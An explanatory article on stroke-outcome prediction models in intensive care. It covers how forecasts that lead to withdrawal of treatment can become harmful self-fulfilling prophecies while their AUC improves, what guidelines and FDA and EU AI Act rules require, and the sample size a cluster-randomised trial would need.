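Some patients with severe strokes need a ventilator or other intensive care to stay alive, and they often can't take part in decisions about that care. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Acute Ischemic Stroke* puts the death rate among stroke patients in intensive care at roughly 20–40%. Between a fifth and a half eventually live independently, depending on which patients a unit admits. Most early deaths after a stroke follow a decision by the patient or a representative to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

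To support such a decision, a prediction would have to establish what will happen if full treatment continues, and that outcome would have to be one this patient would find unacceptable. The mRS grade can't show whether the patient would find it unacceptable, because some people value life at grade 4 and others would not want it.

Stroke-outcome models learn from hospital records that don't distinguish death after treatment was withdrawn from death despite full treatment, since both score 6 on the modified Rankin Scale. Their predictions therefore don't estimate what would happen if treatment continued. If doctors used to withdraw treatment early from patients with a certain kind of scan, a network will learn that the scan predicts death, and its prediction may be accurate for as long as doctors keep doing so.

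An overly hopeful forecast may keep a patient in intensive care for weeks that they would not have wanted, while if treatment stops because of an overly bleak one, a patient who could have recovered dies and nobody finds out. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where a poor prognosis leads doctors and family to withdraw treatment and the patient dies. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. The paper still accepts that withdrawing treatment can be a highly reasonable decision.

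### How a harmful model earns a better score

In a hypothetical hospital with 200 critically ill stroke patients, a model predicts death for 100 and survival for the other 100. If everyone received full treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would die. The model's AUC would be 0.71.

Now suppose the hospital starts using the forecasts. Families and doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of the 100 patients predicted to die, with no further information about who might recover. All 80 die, including 32 who would otherwise have survived. Of the remaining 20, 12 die as before. The model's predictions of death are now right for 92 of the 100 patients instead of 60, and its AUC rises to 0.87. The hospital's quality report would show this as an improvement, although it comes entirely from 32 avoidable deaths. A new model trained on these records would predict a 92% risk of death for similar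 patients.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. They consider patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature x, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. The hospital then adopts a model f that predicts the chance of a good outcome, and treats a patient only if

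f(x) > λ

where λ is a fixed threshold. They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital adopts it, and harmful if the chance of a good outcome falls for one of the groups. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital used to treat everyone, the model is both. Patients below the threshold lose a treatment that helped them. They already had the worse outlook, so the gap between the groups widens and the model separates them more easily.

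The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a high AUC in earlier tests, even at other hospitals, doesn't rule out harm. In simulations with treatments that helped on average, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a hospital gives extra therapy to patients with poor forecasts and the therapy works. Those patients do better than predicted, so the forecasts separate good outcomes from poor ones less well, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon a model that was helping patients.

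Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after adoption only if treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect outcomes. For example, if neurologists respond to a forecast of 70% risk by monitoring a group more closely, and the group's risk falls to 55%, the model is now miscalibrated because its forecast led to better care. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is therefore not enough, and a hospital also needs to record how treatment changed.

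The proof covers a deliberately simple case, while real decisions involve many features and no fixed threshold. It still shows that good accuracy after adoption does not prove a model is safe.

### What guidelines advise about early limits

Guidelines on severe stroke recommend delaying the prognosis to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* advises clinicians to wait at least 48 to 72 hours after admission to intensive care before giving a prognosis, except for the most severely injured patients, whose brain injury immediately threatens their lives. It also cites 2022 American Heart Association advice to postpone new do-not-resuscitate orders and other limits on life-sustaining treatment until at least the second full day in hospital.

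Both recommendations concern bleeding in the brain, whereas these models cover ischaemic strokes, and the first is conditional because the best waiting time is uncertain. But the reasoning applies equally to a large ischaemic stroke. A model that makes a forecast from the first scan gives doctors a precise-looking number within minutes of the patient's arrival, when the guideline recommends waiting.

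A map that highlights a large infarct could make the outcome prediction more persuasive. But no map can justify withdrawing treatment, because it doesn't show what continued treatment would achieve.

### What regulators require

In the United States, software for clinicians falls outside medical device regulation only if it meets all four conditions set by law. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which was issued on 29 January and is final but not legally binding.

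A stroke model that reads scans fails the condition on images, so it remains a device with or without an explanation map. In a similar example from the FDA, software uses clinical characteristics to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It can avoid active oversight if it supports planning and shared decisions, but not if it takes medical images as an input. By analogy, a stroke score based on clinical data might avoid active oversight when used to plan rehabilitation, while a CNN that reads scans would not.

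Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's condition on independent review because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA classes software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a patient should go to a major stroke centre for an intervention as a device, even though the software never analyses the scan itself.

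For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. A map provides almost none of this, but it could help show which key variables influenced a prediction. The FDA faults a hypothetical mammography tool partly for not showing this.

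The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. The Act therefore doesn't require a map. A developer could offer one to help people interpret the output, but would still have to meet the other requirements, and a map that increased over-reliance would make that harder.

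*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The European Commission may also limit requirements that duplicate existing product law, so the final obligations for stroke software could still change.

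### Has anyone run the trial?

No prospective trial has been reported for any of the stroke-outcome models with explanation maps described in the earlier sections. In 2023, Herzog and colleagues said they were planning a prospective controlled trial to test whether their models improve neurologists' forecasts. In August 2026, Nicholson said prospective trials would still be needed to show whether such tools improve decisions and patient outcomes. STOP-Stroke is prospective, but as Nicholson describes it, it examines how clinicians make their own forecasts.

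van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which clinicians have access to the model, and researchers compare the outcomes of their patients. To test a map as well, a trial would need a third group of clinicians who see the forecast and the map. It should record who received thrombectomy and when clinicians limited treatment, since those decisions are how a forecast could change outcomes for better or worse.

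Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in favourable outcomes from 50% to 55%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 1,560 patients per group if chance assigns each patient separately. When it assigns clinicians instead, the number must be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is how strongly the outcomes of one clinician's patients resemble each other. With 50 patients each and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each group needs about 3,100 patients. That is more than the whole Dutch collection of 2,927.

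A trial that measured only the accuracy of neurologists' forecasts, like the one planned in Zurich, could be much smaller. It could support using a model in counselling, but it would not show whether patients do better when the forecast influences who gets a thrombectomy or whose treatment is stopped.
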